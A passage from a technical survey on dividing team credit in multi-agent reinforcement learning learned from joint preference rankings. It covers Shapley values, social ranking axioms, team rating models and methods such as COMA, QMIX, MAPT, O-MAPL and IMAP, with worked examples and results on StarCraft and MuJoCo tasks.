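In the first game, agent 1 arrives first in two of the six possible orders and adds 4 each time. It adds 5 − 1 = 4 if it joins agent 2, and 8 − 0 = 8 if it joins agent 3. In the two orders where it arrives last, it adds 10 − 9 = 1. The average is 22/6, or 3.67. The same calculation for the other agents and the second game gives:

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3.67 | 2.67 |
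| Agent 2 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| Agent 3 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

Agent 1 is therefore worth more than agent 2 in the first game and less in the second. For three agents, the difference between their values simplifies to

φ₁ − φ₂ = ½ [v(1) − v(2)] + ½ [v(1, 3) − v(2, 3)].

Agent 1 does better alone than agent 2, but agent 2 is the better partner for agent 3. How the two compare overall depends on which advantage is larger. In the first game, agent 1 is 3 points ahead alone and 1 point behind as a partner. In the second, it is 1 point ahead alone and 3 points behind as a partner. A perfect ranking shows that both advantages exist but not how large they are.

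Bradley–Terry noise would settle the question, because the probability of preferring one team to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. A judge would prefer agents 1 and 3 to agents 1 and 2 about 95% of the time in the first game and 73% in the second. The learner would need many judgements of the same teams, and would have to assume that the judge's errors follow the model.

### When the order is enough

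Doignon, Moretti and Öztürk (2022), in *On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games*, work out when a ranking of teams determines the ranking of their members. They study a family of measures that includes the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which averages what an agent adds to every possible set of companions, giving each set equal weight. Without extra conditions, the order of the teams may determine nothing about the order of their members. In one example, two games have the same order of teams, but the Banzhaf index ranks three players in opposite orders.

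For the Banzhaf index, they give an exact test for any two agents. It compares the teams that contain the first agent but not the second with the teams that contain the second but not the first, each listed from worst to best. If every team in one list does at least as well as the team in the same position in the other, the order of the teams determines which agent ranks higher. If each list has the better team at some position, values consistent with that order can be chosen to put either agent first. In the example above, agent 2's best team without agent 1 beats agent 1's best team without agent 2, but agent 1's worst such team beats agent 2's worst. The other two pairs of agents fail the test in the same way, so the order of the teams doesn't determine which agent ranks higher in any pair. With three agents, differences in Shapley value equal differences in Banzhaf index, so the same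 is true of the Shapley value.

Doignon and colleagues also prove that the order of the teams is enough to rank their members by Shapley value if every team either succeeds or fails. With three grades, the order is not always enough. Suppose agent a is worth nothing alone but raises any team it joins to the top grade, while agents b and c earn the middle grade alone or together. If the bottom grade is 0 and the middle grade is 1, agent a has a higher Shapley value than b when the top grade is above 2 and a lower one when it is below 2, even though the teams are ranked the same way in both cases.

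Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, found the same problem in real data. They treated the examples used to train a model as members of a team and measured what each contributed to the model's performance. Replacing the mean squared error with its square root leaves the order of any two models unchanged, but it could substantially change a typical training example's rank by Shapley value or Banzhaf index. A simpler measure, leave-one-out, avoids this problem. It gives each member the value of the full team minus the value of the team without that member, so its ranking depends only on the order of the teams. But it uses very few of the teams. In the two games above, it ranks the agents 3, 2, 1, while their results when each works alone rank them 1, 2, 3.

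All these measures except leave-one-out also need values for much smaller teams, but the recordings behind MA-TREX always contain the full team. Someone would have to record the other agents with one removed, and decide whether the removed agent is switched off, stands still or acts at random. Such a decision can matter a lot, as Diehl and Wilson show with a credit dataset, where different ways of scoring very small training sets could change the median example's share by about five times the average share.

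### Rating players from team results

Sports officials often want to rate individual players but have only team results. In *Ranking Individuals by Group Comparisons*, Huang, Lin and Weng (2008) assume that each player has a single ability score, the same in every team, and that a team's ability is the sum of its members' scores. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the chance that one team beats another.

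Three matches are enough to compare four players if each match is repeated often enough to estimate the chances of winning. Let a be the combined ability of players 1 and 2 minus that of players 3 and 4, b the same difference when 1 and 3 play 2 and 4, and c the difference when 1 and 4 play 2 and 3. Then player 1's advantage is (b + c)/2 over player 2, (a + c)/2 over player 3 and (a + b)/2 over player 4. If only the first match is ever played, the data are enough to estimate a, but not how it divides between partners.

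The general condition uses a matrix with one row per match and one column per player. An entry is 1 if the player is on the first team, −1 if on the second, and 0 if absent. Huang, Lin and Weng prove that the abilities are unique if and only if the rank of the matrix equals the number of players, which requires players to change teams often. (The condition can't hold if both teams always have the same size, because adding the same amount to every player's ability then changes nothing, but this doesn't affect the ranking.) Players who always appear together act as a single "virtual player", whose ability the model can divide among them in any way. To choose one division, the method adds a small penalty on large abilities, on the grounds that players should count as equal before any matches. This penalty gives two inseparable players equal ratings, whatever the match results.

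The method was applied to the 2005 Bermuda Bowl, a world championship in bridge. Because bridge partners rarely change, the ratings were for 69 partnerships rather than individual players. They were based on 231 matches in which each team fielded two partnerships at a time. One American partnership ranked 25th by the average result of its matches, but between 65th and 67th in four of the models. The average gives a weak partnership credit for its strong teammates.

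The models fitted the recorded matches well. Among matches where a method ranked every member of one team above every member of the other, the maximum-likelihood version got 6 of 51 wrong, while simple averages got 35 of 132 wrong. But on matches left out of the fit, all the methods predicted the winner about as badly as guessing. Huang, Lin and Weng attribute this to the tournament format, in which each pair of national teams met only once, so leaving out a match removed the only direct evidence of how those two teams compared. Good agreement with the recorded results is therefore weak evidence that the individual ratings are right.

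TrueSkill, which Herbrich and Graepel introduced in 2007, rates players in online games, where teams can form at any time. It generalises the Elo system from chess and also adds up the contributions of teammates. It estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after every game. The initial estimates have a similar effect to the penalty in the bridge study. Two newcomers who always play together start with the same estimates and receive the same updates, so their ratings stay equal even if one of them does all the work.

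### Choosing which teams to compare

A learner that can choose its comparisons may need only a weaker assumption than additivity. *Dueling Bandits with Team Comparisons* (Cohen, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Mansour, 2021) studies a learner that repeatedly picks two non-overlapping teams of k players from a pool of n and sees which team wins. The result is noisy, but the better team wins more than half the time. The learner tries to find a team that would beat every team it can face, using as few matches as possible.

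Under the consistency assumption, if replacing player b with player a improves one team, it improves every team of that size. The players can then be ranked, although a team's value need not be the sum of its members' contributions. Consistency rules out a player who is better than another with some teammates and worse with others. A second assumption, strong stochastic transitivity, is that a wider gap between two teams never makes the better team less likely to win.

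Even so, part of the order can remain hidden. Suppose there are four players in teams of two, and the teams rank from best to worst as 12, 13, 14, 23, 24, 34, where 12 stands for players 1 and 2. There are only three possible matches, and player 1's team is the favourite in each. If it wins all three with the same probability, the results don't show that player 2 is the best partner. From these equal probabilities, the additive model of Huang, Lin and Weng would conclude that players 2, 3 and 4 are equally good, which is wrong because 12 is better than 13 and 13 is better than 14.

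Cohen and colleagues prove exactly when match results can show that player a is better than player b. There must be either a set of companions with whom a wins more often than b against the same opponents, or two sets of companions for which swapping a and b changes the odds in a's favour. They call such a set of matches a witness. Without a witness, no number of matches can show that a is better.

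Where the necessary witnesses exist, the learner can find the best k players without trying every match. With 20 players in teams of five, there are about 23 million possible matches. The number the method needs grows in proportion to (n + k log k)/Δ², apart from a slowly growing factor, where Δ measures how easily the results distinguish the k-th best player from the next one. Halving Δ quadruples the number of matches, so the learner needs many more when these two players are hard to tell apart.

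The restriction to separate teams comes from sport, where nobody can play for both sides. A judge of recordings can compare teams that share a member, such as agents 1 and 2 with agents 1 and 3. In the four-player example, that comparison would show that player 2 is a better partner for player 1 than player 3 is. If consistency holds, player 2 would also be better than player 3 as an addition to any other team. Ranked recordings that change one agent at a time can therefore reveal an order among agents that can't be recovered from matches between separate teams.

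### Ranking members from a ranking of groups

The social ranking problem starts from the order of the teams alone. Moretti and Öztürk (2017), in *Some Axiomatic and Algorithmic Perspectives on the Social Ranking Problem*, give the example of a manager who has ranked every combination of three employees by performance and wants to rank the employees. Instead of assuming that the employees have hidden abilities, they list properties that a reasonable method should have and ask which methods have them:

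- Dominance: if replacing agent j with agent i never makes a team worse, i should rank at least as high as j, and strictly higher if the change sometimes makes a team better.
- Symmetry: if i beats j as often as p beats q, and loses as often, with companions of each number, then i and j should stand in the same relation as p and q.
- Independence of irrelevant coalitions: the order of i and j should depend only on comparisons between teams that differ by having i in place of j.

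With four or more agents, no method that always produces a consistent ranking can satisfy both dominance and symmetry. The proof uses a ranking of teams in which agent 1 does better than agent 3 with one teammate and worse with another, so symmetry requires them to tie. Agents 2 and 3 must tie for the same reason. Consistency then requires agents 1 and 2 to tie, but agent 1 does better than agent 2 when paired with agent 3 and never does worse, so dominance requires agent 1 to rank strictly higher.

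Other combinations of properties can be satisfied but are too restrictive. Suppose i and j differ only in teams of one size, and each is sometimes the better choice. Symmetry and independence then force a tie, even if i is better with nine sets of companions and j with only one. Dominance and independence can force a method to use only the results for teams of one size, which Moretti and Öztürk call a dictatorship of the cardinality.

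In *Ceteris Paribus Majority for Social Ranking*, Haret, Khani and colleagues (2018) propose ranking two agents by a vote. Each set of companions counts as one vote for the agent with whom it forms the higher-ranked team, and the agent with more votes ranks higher. They prove that, for two agents, this is the only method that counts all sets of companions equally, treats both agents alike and breaks a tie when a single vote changes in one agent's favour. With more agents, the results can form a cycle. In their example, a department has ranked ten teams drawn from five researchers. Researcher 2 beats researcher 1 by two votes to one, researcher 3 beats researcher 2 by one to none, and researcher 1 beats researcher 3 by one to none.

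The cycles disappear under a condition that Haret and colleagues adapt from voting theory. The agents must fit on a line, perhaps from cautious to bold, so that among any three, the middle one is never the worst to add to a team and the two outer ones are never the best pair to add. A team that needs one specialist from each end of the line would break this condition.

Khani, Moretti and Öztürk (2019), in *An Ordinal Banzhaf Index for Social Ranking*, adapt the Banzhaf index to work without numerical values. According to *Mill's canons meet social ranking* (2025), an agent's score is the number of times its arrival raises a team's position in the ranking, minus the number of times its arrival lowers it. This can identify an agent that hinders its teams. It cannot distinguish between agents if every arrival improves the team, because they then all have the same score.

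Lexicographic excellence, or lex-cel, ranks agents by how many teams in the top class they belong to, using the second class only to break ties, then the third, and so on. *Desirability and social rankings* (2024) formally defines lex-cel and a variant called L⁽¹⁾, which gives priority to smaller teams within each class. *Lexicographic Social Ranking on Monotonic Coalitional Rankings* (2026) studies both methods for rankings in which adding a member never makes a team worse.

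The two games used for the Shapley value have such a ranking. These methods give the following results for it, leaving out the empty team:

| Method | Basis of comparison | Order of the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Individual results | Each agent alone | 1, 2, 3 |
| Leave-one-out | The full team without each agent | 3, 2, 1 |
| Lex-cel | Membership of the best teams | 3, 2, 1 |
| Ceteris paribus majority | Votes by sets of companions | All tied |
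| Ordinal Banzhaf index | Arrivals that help minus arrivals that harm | All tied |

This example is particularly hard. Moretti and Öztürk show that dominance and symmetry allow only two strict orders of its agents: 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1. The ranking of the teams doesn't determine which order to use. That depends on whether the user cares more about agents that can manage alone or agents the team would do worse without.

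### Recent work on incomplete and multiple rankings

Lex-cel can give strange results when the judge has seen only some of the possible teams, as will nearly always be true of recordings. Suppose agents 1 and 2 together are the best team, and the bottom class contains one other team with agent 1 and two others with agent 2. Lex-cel ranks agent 2 higher only because it appears in more of the bad teams. If the judge then moves agent 1's bad team slightly above the other two, agent 1 ranks higher. *Consistencies in Social Ranking* (2026) proves that lex-cel violates the requirement that, when only some teams are available, rearranging the worst class should not overturn a strict ranking of the agents. The problem doesn't arise when all possible teams are present, because every agent then belongs to the same number of teams, so two agents cannot differ only in the bottom class.

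Small changes at the top can also reverse lex-cel's ranking. If neither of two agents belongs to a team in the top class, promoting one agent's team from the second class to the top can put that agent ahead, even if the other has many more teams in the second class. *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking* (2026) includes an axiom under which moving one team to a neighbouring class may create or break a tie but may not reverse a strict ranking. The Borda rule, which gives each agent points according to the positions of all its teams, changes more gradually. But it assumes that each step in the ranking is worth the same, and a joint ranking provides no evidence for that. In the three-agent example, it gives every agent the same score.

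Several judges, or one judge with several criteria, may produce more than one ranking of the same teams. Suzuki (2026), in *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals*, considers three ways in which a method should handle them consistently:

- If one ranking ends with the team that another begins with, joining the two at that team should not change the result.
- If one splits the teams into two groups and an agent ranks at least as high as another in both, it should also do so overall.
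- If one splits the set of rankings in two, for example by separating research from teaching, an agent that ranks at least as high as another in both parts should also do so overall.

Suzuki proves that any two of these requirements conflict once one adds other natural conditions, such as treating all individuals alike, though each looks harmless on its own. Extending lex-cel to several rankings under any of the three requirements means losing some of its basic properties. Suzuki therefore weakens the requirements and models a new version of lex-cel on a rule by the economist Amartya Sen, which treats two options as tied unless the evidence for one of them is unanimous. The result is not always a consistent ranking. For example, agent 1 may tie with agent 2, and agent 2 with agent 3, while agent 1 ranks strictly above agent 3.

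## Dividing a learned team reward using joint rankings alone

A social ranking gives each agent one rank based on all its behaviour. Training a team requires a finer signal that rises whenever an agent's own action helps the team. MA-TREX relies on MADDPG's critics for this signal. Researchers working with known team rewards have developed more explicit ways to divide the credit, and several recent methods build such a division into a model that learns only from joint rankings.

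### Dividing a known reward

The difference reward compares what the team received with what it would have received if one agent had done something else:

Dᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, (cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)).

Here a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, and cᵢ is a default for agent i, such as standing still or being absent. Agent i's action does not affect the second term, so any change in its action that raises Dᵢ raises the team reward by the same amount.

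Suppose two agents stand on the same landmark and a third stands alone on another, for a team reward of 2. Removing the third agent would lower the reward to 1, so its difference reward is 1. Removing either one of the other two would leave the reward at 2, so each of them gets 0. The difference rewards add up to 1, so unlike Shapley values, they don't divide the full team reward among the agents. But if the other agents' actions stay fixed, any change that raises an agent's difference reward also raises the team reward.

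Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, applies the same idea to long-term value. It uses a critic Q(s, a), which estimates the team return to expect after joint action a, and replaces the default action with an average over the agent's own policy:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, (a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)).

In the game with payoffs of 10 and 6, suppose both agents choose at random and play (A, B), which earns 0. When its partner plays B, the first agent averages 3, so its advantage is −3. When its partner plays A, the second agent averages 5, so its advantage is −5. Each agent learns to avoid the action it took, and the second learns this more strongly because it had more to gain by switching.

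Value decomposition avoids explicit counterfactuals. As Mu and colleagues summarise it, value decomposition networks (VDN) and QMIX learn a value function for each agent and combine them into a team value. VDN adds them up:

Q_tot = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ),

where oᵢ is what agent i observes. QMIX allows any combination that never falls when one agent's value rises:

Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

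This condition makes decentralised execution easy because the team maximises Q_tot when each agent picks its own highest-valued action. Five agents with ten actions each need to compare only 50 values in total, instead of 100,000.

The restriction has a cost, because monotonic mixing can't represent the game with payoffs of 10 and 6. If the first agent's value for A is at least as high as its value for B, then (A, B) must score at least as high as (B, B), but the true rewards are 0 and 6. If its value for B is higher, then (B, A) must score at least as high as (A, A), but the true rewards are 0 and 10. The model has to compromise, and the compromise depends on the data. The table shows the best monotonic fits by least squares:

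| Joint action | True reward | Fit when all four are equally common | Fit when each agent picks B 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| (A, B) | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (B, A) | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (B, B) | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The team learns to play (A, A) from balanced data, although the model greatly underrates (B, B). The team learns to play (B, B) when the data comes from a team that has nearly settled on B. The learner received the exact rewards in both cases.

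### Counterfactuals outside the ranked data

When the reward is learned, the network computes both terms of the difference reward. The ranked data constrain its score for the team's actual behaviour, but perhaps not for the counterfactual behaviour.

A network that has learned only that (A, A) beats (B, B) might score them correctly, at 10 and 6, but score the mismatch (A, B) at 50. With B as the default action, the second agent's difference reward at (A, A) is 10 − 50 = −40. Training on this reward would push that agent away from A, even though (A, A) is the best joint action.

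Every counterfactual of this kind is a unilateral deviation from recorded behaviour. For a team at an equilibrium, the baseline in COMA therefore needs the same data that unilateral coverage requires. A team that is still learning is usually not at an equilibrium, so the baseline needs deviations from the team's current behaviour.

MA-TREX tries the missing joint actions in a simulator, but the problem remains because the network may score those actions wrongly, and MADDPG's critics learn from its scores.

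VDN assumes that the team's value is the sum of one value per agent, so it can predict a high value for joint behaviour that nobody has recorded. Suppose the data show only (A, A), worth 10, and (B, B), worth 6. To fit them, VDN needs Q₁(A) + Q₂(A) = 10 and Q₁(B) + Q₂(B) = 6. Its predictions for the two mismatches, (A, B) and (B, A), then always add up to 16, so at least one is 8 or more, though both mismatches are worth 0.

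### MAPT and the StarCraft task MMM2

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings, and the whole team receives one reward. The task names describe the armies, so in 5m_vs_6m, five marines fight six. MMM2 is a hard battle with three types of unit, one of which heals the others. A newer version, SMACv2, varies the units and their starting positions.

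Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Global Preferences*, introduced the multi-agent preference transformer (MAPT). A transformer is a neural network that computes weights, called attention, for how much each item in a sequence should draw on the others. MAPT chains transformers together to model both how the agents depend on one another and how one moment depends on others. For example, the score for a healer's action could depend on whether the unit it heals goes on to win its fight.

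Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, write the predicted return of a recording in a form that covers MAPT and simpler networks:

G = Σₜ wₜ · AGG(ρ₁ₜ, …, ρₙₜ),

where ρᵢₜ is a score for agent i's observation and action at step t, wₜ is the weight of that step, and AGG combines the agents' scores. In a plain network, AGG is an average and every step has the same weight. In MAPT, a transformer does the combining and the network learns the weights of the steps. Two returns then go into the Bradley–Terry formula as usual, and the joint ranking provides the only label.

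The architecture can represent a division of credit, but joint rankings don't determine which division is correct. Suppose two agents have scores of 3 and 1 with equal weights, for a combined score of 2. Scores of 1 and 5 with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 also give 2, but reverse the order of the agents. The network's design and training determine which division it learns, and more joint rankings of the same behaviour would not correct a wrong one.

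Zhu and colleagues report large improvements in cooperative tasks and say that the learned reward closely resembles rewards designed by experts. Kou and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion on MMM2. They plotted MAPT's predictions against the true reward and found that MAPT failed to reconstruct the team reward, let alone its division. The true rewards ranged from 0 to 1 and the predictions from about −2 to 6. This difference in scale would be harmless if the predictions tracked the true values, but they did not. The evidence is one plot for one task, without a correlation coefficient. Kou and colleagues also built their datasets from teams that mixed agents of different skill, which makes a joint label harder to interpret. MAPT may well do better on teams whose members are equally skilled.

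The same study shows that the team's performance is weak evidence about the reward. Kou and colleagues trained policies on MMM2 with ICQ, an offline algorithm, using different rewards. Their "low" dataset mixes poor and medium agents, and the "medium" dataset mixes poor and good ones.

| Dataset | Return with true reward | Return with MAPT's reward | Return with a plain network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
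| Low | 6.37 | 6.10 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 9.14 | 5.80 | 0.21 |

On the low dataset, MAPT's reward trained a team almost as well as the true reward did. Across all 24 datasets, it beat the true reward on five, and on one of these, with three marines, the return was 11.1 against 7.68. No learned reward can be more accurate than the true one, so the gains must have another cause, such as a reward that happened to be easier to learn from or ordinary variation between runs. On other datasets MAPT's reward was nearly useless, with one return of 0.5 against the true reward's 13.9.

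These comparisons also test MAPT under easier conditions than joint rankings alone, because Kou and colleagues gave all the reward networks additional labels for individual agents. They did so for fairness, since their own method, AMADPO, also learns from such labels.

### From rankings to values in O-MAPL

MAPT learns a reward and leaves the policy to another algorithm. *O-MAPL*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, learns the team's values directly from the comparisons. It starts from an objective that penalises a joint policy π for departing from the behaviour μ in the recordings. At each step the team receives

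r(s, a) − β log(π(a|s) / μ(a|s)),

where a larger β keeps the team closer to the recordings. The best achievable value of a state is then a soft maximum over joint actions:

V(s) = β log Σ μ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β).

The value of a joint action is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

Since V follows from Q, every Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward. The learner can therefore put Q(s, a) − γV(s′) in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and fit Q to the ranking. The best policy follows at once:

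π(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

For example, let β = 1 and take a state with two equally common joint actions, with Q-values of 2 and 0. The soft maximum is 1.43, and the policy chooses the better action 88% of the time. Suppose an earlier action with a Q-value of 1.5 leads to this state. With γ = 0.9, that action's implied reward is 1.5 − 0.9 × 1.43, or 0.21.

With several agents, the soft maximum runs over all joint actions, which quickly becomes impractical. O-MAPL therefore builds the team's values from local ones:

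Q_tot = Σ wᵢqᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ) + b and V_tot = Σ wᵢvᵢ(oᵢ) + b, with wᵢ ≥ 0.

Training alternates between two steps. The first step adjusts the local Q-values and the weights to fit the ranking. The second adjusts the local state values so that V_tot approaches the soft maximum of Q_tot, using a loss that needs only recorded joint actions.

### Convexity and consistency

*O-MAPL* proves that this linear mixing makes the learning problem convex when the weights are fixed. The implied return of a recording is then a linear function of the local values. The log-likelihood of a comparison is a concave function of the difference between two returns, so it is also concave in the local values, and any local maximum is a global one. With a two-layer mixing network, the return is no longer linear in the local values, so the guarantee is lost. Such networks also tended to overfit in earlier offline work.

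The guarantee holds for the local values when the weights are fixed, and for the weights when the local values are fixed. It doesn't hold when both vary, because the model multiplies them. For example, a weight of 2 with a value of 3 gives the same product, 6, as a weight of 3 with a value of 2, but the point halfway between them gives 6.25. If a product of 6 fits best, the halfway point fits worse than either pair. The guarantee also doesn't cover the parameters of the neural networks that compute the values.

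Concavity also doesn't make the division unique, although the paper describes convergence as unique. With equal weights, adding a constant to one agent's local values and subtracting it from another's leaves the total unchanged. That shift is harmless, but the practical algorithm allows more serious changes because its weights and the offset b in Q_tot depend on all the agents' observations and on the joint action. The offset alone could hold the entire table for the game with payoffs of 10 and 6 while every local Q-value stayed at zero. This flexibility lets O-MAPL represent games that VDN and QMIX cannot, but the local values need not reflect what each agent contributed.

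The other theoretical property, global–local consistency, concerns how the agents get their policies. Each agent imitates its own recorded actions, giving more weight to those that belonged to a good joint action. It maximises the average of

exp((Q_tot − V_tot)/β) · log πᵢ(aᵢ|oᵢ).

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the same team objective splits into one part per agent. If each agent solves its own part, their joint policy is the best solution to the team's imitation problem among policies in which the agents choose independently.

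That solution can still earn much less than a coordinated one. Suppose the four joint actions in the game with payoffs of 10 and 6 are equally common in the recordings and β = 4. The best coordinated policy then picks (A, A) 65% of the time and (B, B) 24%, for an average reward of 8.0. The consistent local policies have each agent pick A 71% of the time. They mismatch in 41% of cases and average 5.5. (In this example, the agents could avoid the mismatches by always taking their likeliest action.)

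This last step also hardly uses the division. It gives every agent's action the same weight, computed from the team's values, whether or not that agent helped. Each agent learns which of its actions tend to occur in good joint actions, so the method depends on recordings in which an agent's behaviour varies separately from its partners'.

### What O-MAPL's results show about its division

The experiments used 2,000 pairs of recordings for each StarCraft task. No dataset of human comparisons existed for these tasks, so one set of labels simply preferred the recording from the better team. The language model GPT-4o supplied another. The table gives win rates in percent with the first set of labels:

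| Task | Independent learners | Reward model first | Plain sum | O-MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 60.4 | 63.5 | 71.1 | 74.4 |
| corridor | 89.8 | 49.0 | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 28.5 | 40.6 | 47.9 | 53.7 |
| Zerg, 20 against 23 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 22.8 | 24.4 | 32.5 | 35.1 |

Each independent learner applies a single-agent version of the method. The plain sum adds the local values with every weight set to 1, as VDN does. Imitating the preferred recordings gave an average win rate of 25.8%, higher than either independent learning or the approach that learned a reward model first.

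Most of the improvement over independent learners, 9.7 points out of 12.3, came from fitting the ranking with a sum of local values. Learning the weights added 2.6 points on average, but the plain sum won more often on two tasks and tied on a third. The spread of individual results is often above 20 points, so many single-task differences may be due to chance. GPT-4o's labels raised O-MAPL's average to 38.5%, so better joint labels helped at least as much as the learned weights.

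The pattern was similar on multi-agent MuJoCo, where each agent controls some of the joints of one simulated robot. With 1,000 pairs per task, O-MAPL's return on Hopper was 1,114, compared with 890 for the best alternative. The margins were much smaller on Ant (1,406 against 1,376) and HalfCheetah (4,382 against 4,288).

Fixing all the weights at 1 would probably have hurt performance more if an accurate division were essential. The results suggest that many divisions train a team about equally well, although local values can adapt to fixed weights, so both versions may have found a similar division. Win rates can't establish whether a division is accurate. A researcher could test this more directly in a simulator by replaying an episode with one agent's action changed, measuring the change in the true team return, and checking whether the learned local values predict it.

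### Local advantages from end-of-episode results

O-MAPL stops using its local values once the agents have their policies. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) uses local values to give each agent its own training signal. The paper studies teams that learn by acting but receive a reward only at the end of an episode. Its method, IMAP, compares the results of pairs of episodes to produce a joint ranking, then learns local values from that ranking much as O-MAPL does.

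Each agent's local values imply a local reward,

rᵢ = qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ) − γE[vᵢ(o′ᵢ)],

and the team reward R is the weighted sum of these plus a constant. A standard algorithm, MAPPO, would train every agent on the same global advantage, which measures how much better a joint action turned out than expected. For a single step it is

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is a critic's estimate of the team's future return. IMAP keeps this for training the critic but gives each agent a local advantage:

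δᵢ = rᵢ + (γ/wᵢ)(V(s′) − V(s)).

Bui and colleagues state that the weighted local advantages add up to the global advantage, apart from a constant. But suppose two agents each have a weight of 1, their local rewards are 1 and 0, and V rises from 4 to 5. Ignoring the discount and the constant, the global advantage is 2. With the formula as printed, the local advantages are 2 and 1, which add up to 3 because the rise in V is counted once for each agent.

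Counting the rise in V twice makes the local advantages a poor division of the team's success, but it doesn't harm this kind of training. Both signals should include the rise because either agent's action may have caused it. The partner's immediate local reward depends only on the partner's own observation and action, so it is noise for the other agent. Removing it makes a one-step update less erratic without changing its average direction. Difference rewards can also be right for learning without adding up to the team's reward.

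Their value for training still depends on the learned team reward. The paper proves that if judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data contain every possible pair of trajectories many times, the learned returns approach the true ones up to a constant. The proof does not cover the individual local rewards.

On SMACv2, IMAP did much better than its alternatives:

| Task | MAPPO on final results | Step rewards from regression | IMAP, ranking by results | IMAP, ranking by a language model |
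|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 44.0 | 48.3 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 32.0 | 38.1 | 46.8 | 55.5 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 17.2 | 18.4 |

The numbers are win rates in percent over five runs. On HalfCheetah, the version that ranks by results reached a return of 3,854, compared with 2,479 for regression. Most of these gains could come from the learned step rewards rather than their division among agents. In a more specific comparison, Bui and colleagues kept the learned reward but gave all agents the shared advantage, and they report that the local advantages consistently did better. This is good evidence that separate signals help training, though even an inaccurate division could help if it removes enough noise.

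### Dividing credit over time

The same problem arises with a single agent, whose score for a recording has to be divided among time steps. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a standard reward network trained on comparisons of a simulated robot arm's behaviour learned almost flat rewards within a recording. In one task, more than 40% of the true rewards were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most of the network's rewards were around 0.4 to 0.5. They explain that the network only has to score the better recording a little higher overall, which it can do without finding the decisive moments. On the particle tasks, learned rewards tended to bunch into spikes instead, which the pairwise loss also permits.

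Gao and colleagues use one expert demonstration to give more weight to the rewards for steps that resemble something the expert did, then put the weighted rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula. With 100 comparisons, success at closing a box rose from 1.6% with the standard network to 46.8% with the weighted version, but success at pulling a lever rose only from 98.0% to 98.4%. Poor credit assignment thus severely hurts performance on some tasks and barely affects others. For this reason, they avoided a popular set of robot-locomotion datasets on which earlier work had found that agents can achieve high returns even with incorrect rewards.

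Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, attribute the difficulty to a change in how the network is used. Training constrains its total score for a whole segment, but policy learning then uses its score for a single step, an input unlike those it was trained on. A counterfactual about one agent similarly takes the network outside its training data. PAWS avoids scoring single steps. It computes one score A(τ) for a segment τ and imitates every action in it with the same weight, proportional to exp(A(τ)/λ), where λ controls how strongly the policy favours the best segments. Taranovic and colleagues report consistent improvements over existing methods on simulated robot tasks.

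O-MAPL's imitation step gives every agent's action the weight of the joint action it belonged to, just as PAWS shares one weight across time steps. Both steps can produce a good policy without a correct division of credit. But an engineer deciding which agent to retrain needs a correct division among the agents, and a high win rate is not evidence that the learned values contain one.

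## Asking for comparisons of individual agents

Joint rankings do not determine how to divide credit among the agents, so several research groups have asked the judge about it directly. They collect agent-level preferences, for which the judge evaluates one agent's behaviour instead of the whole team's. These preferences can contain information that no joint ranking does, but someone has to supply them, and one agent's behaviour can be harder to judge than the team's.

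### When the better team has the worse player

Kou and colleagues explain the need for these labels with two recordings of a team of three. The judge prefers the first recording. Agents 1 and 2 do play better in it, but agent 3 plays better in the second. To put numbers on this, suppose that the agents' contributions simply add up:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recording (preferred) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
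| Second recording (rejected) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A learner that copies only preferred recordings copies agent 3's poor play along with the good play of the other two. Its expected return is 7, while a team that combined the best play from both recordings would reach 9. Methods that also move the policies away from rejected recordings do more damage here, because they train agent 3 to avoid its own good play.

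Such conflicts should be common. If each agent is equally likely to do better in either recording, independently of its teammates, all three agents' results match the team's in only one pair in four, and all five match in a team of five in only one pair in sixteen. Conflicts are rarer when teammates succeed or fail together, and more frequent when their skills vary, as in the robot teams Kou and colleagues mention, whose human operators differ in skill.

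With enough data, joint rankings could resolve some of these conflicts. If the team's reward is the sum of the agents' contributions and the agents' behaviour varies independently, agent 3's good play will also appear in recordings that the judge prefers, so agent-level labels mainly reduce the amount of data needed. If the reward isn't a simple sum, the labels can be misleading. Agent 3 may have looked good in the second recording because its weak teammates left it more to do, and the same play could get in the way of two strong teammates.

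### Which agents the judge compares

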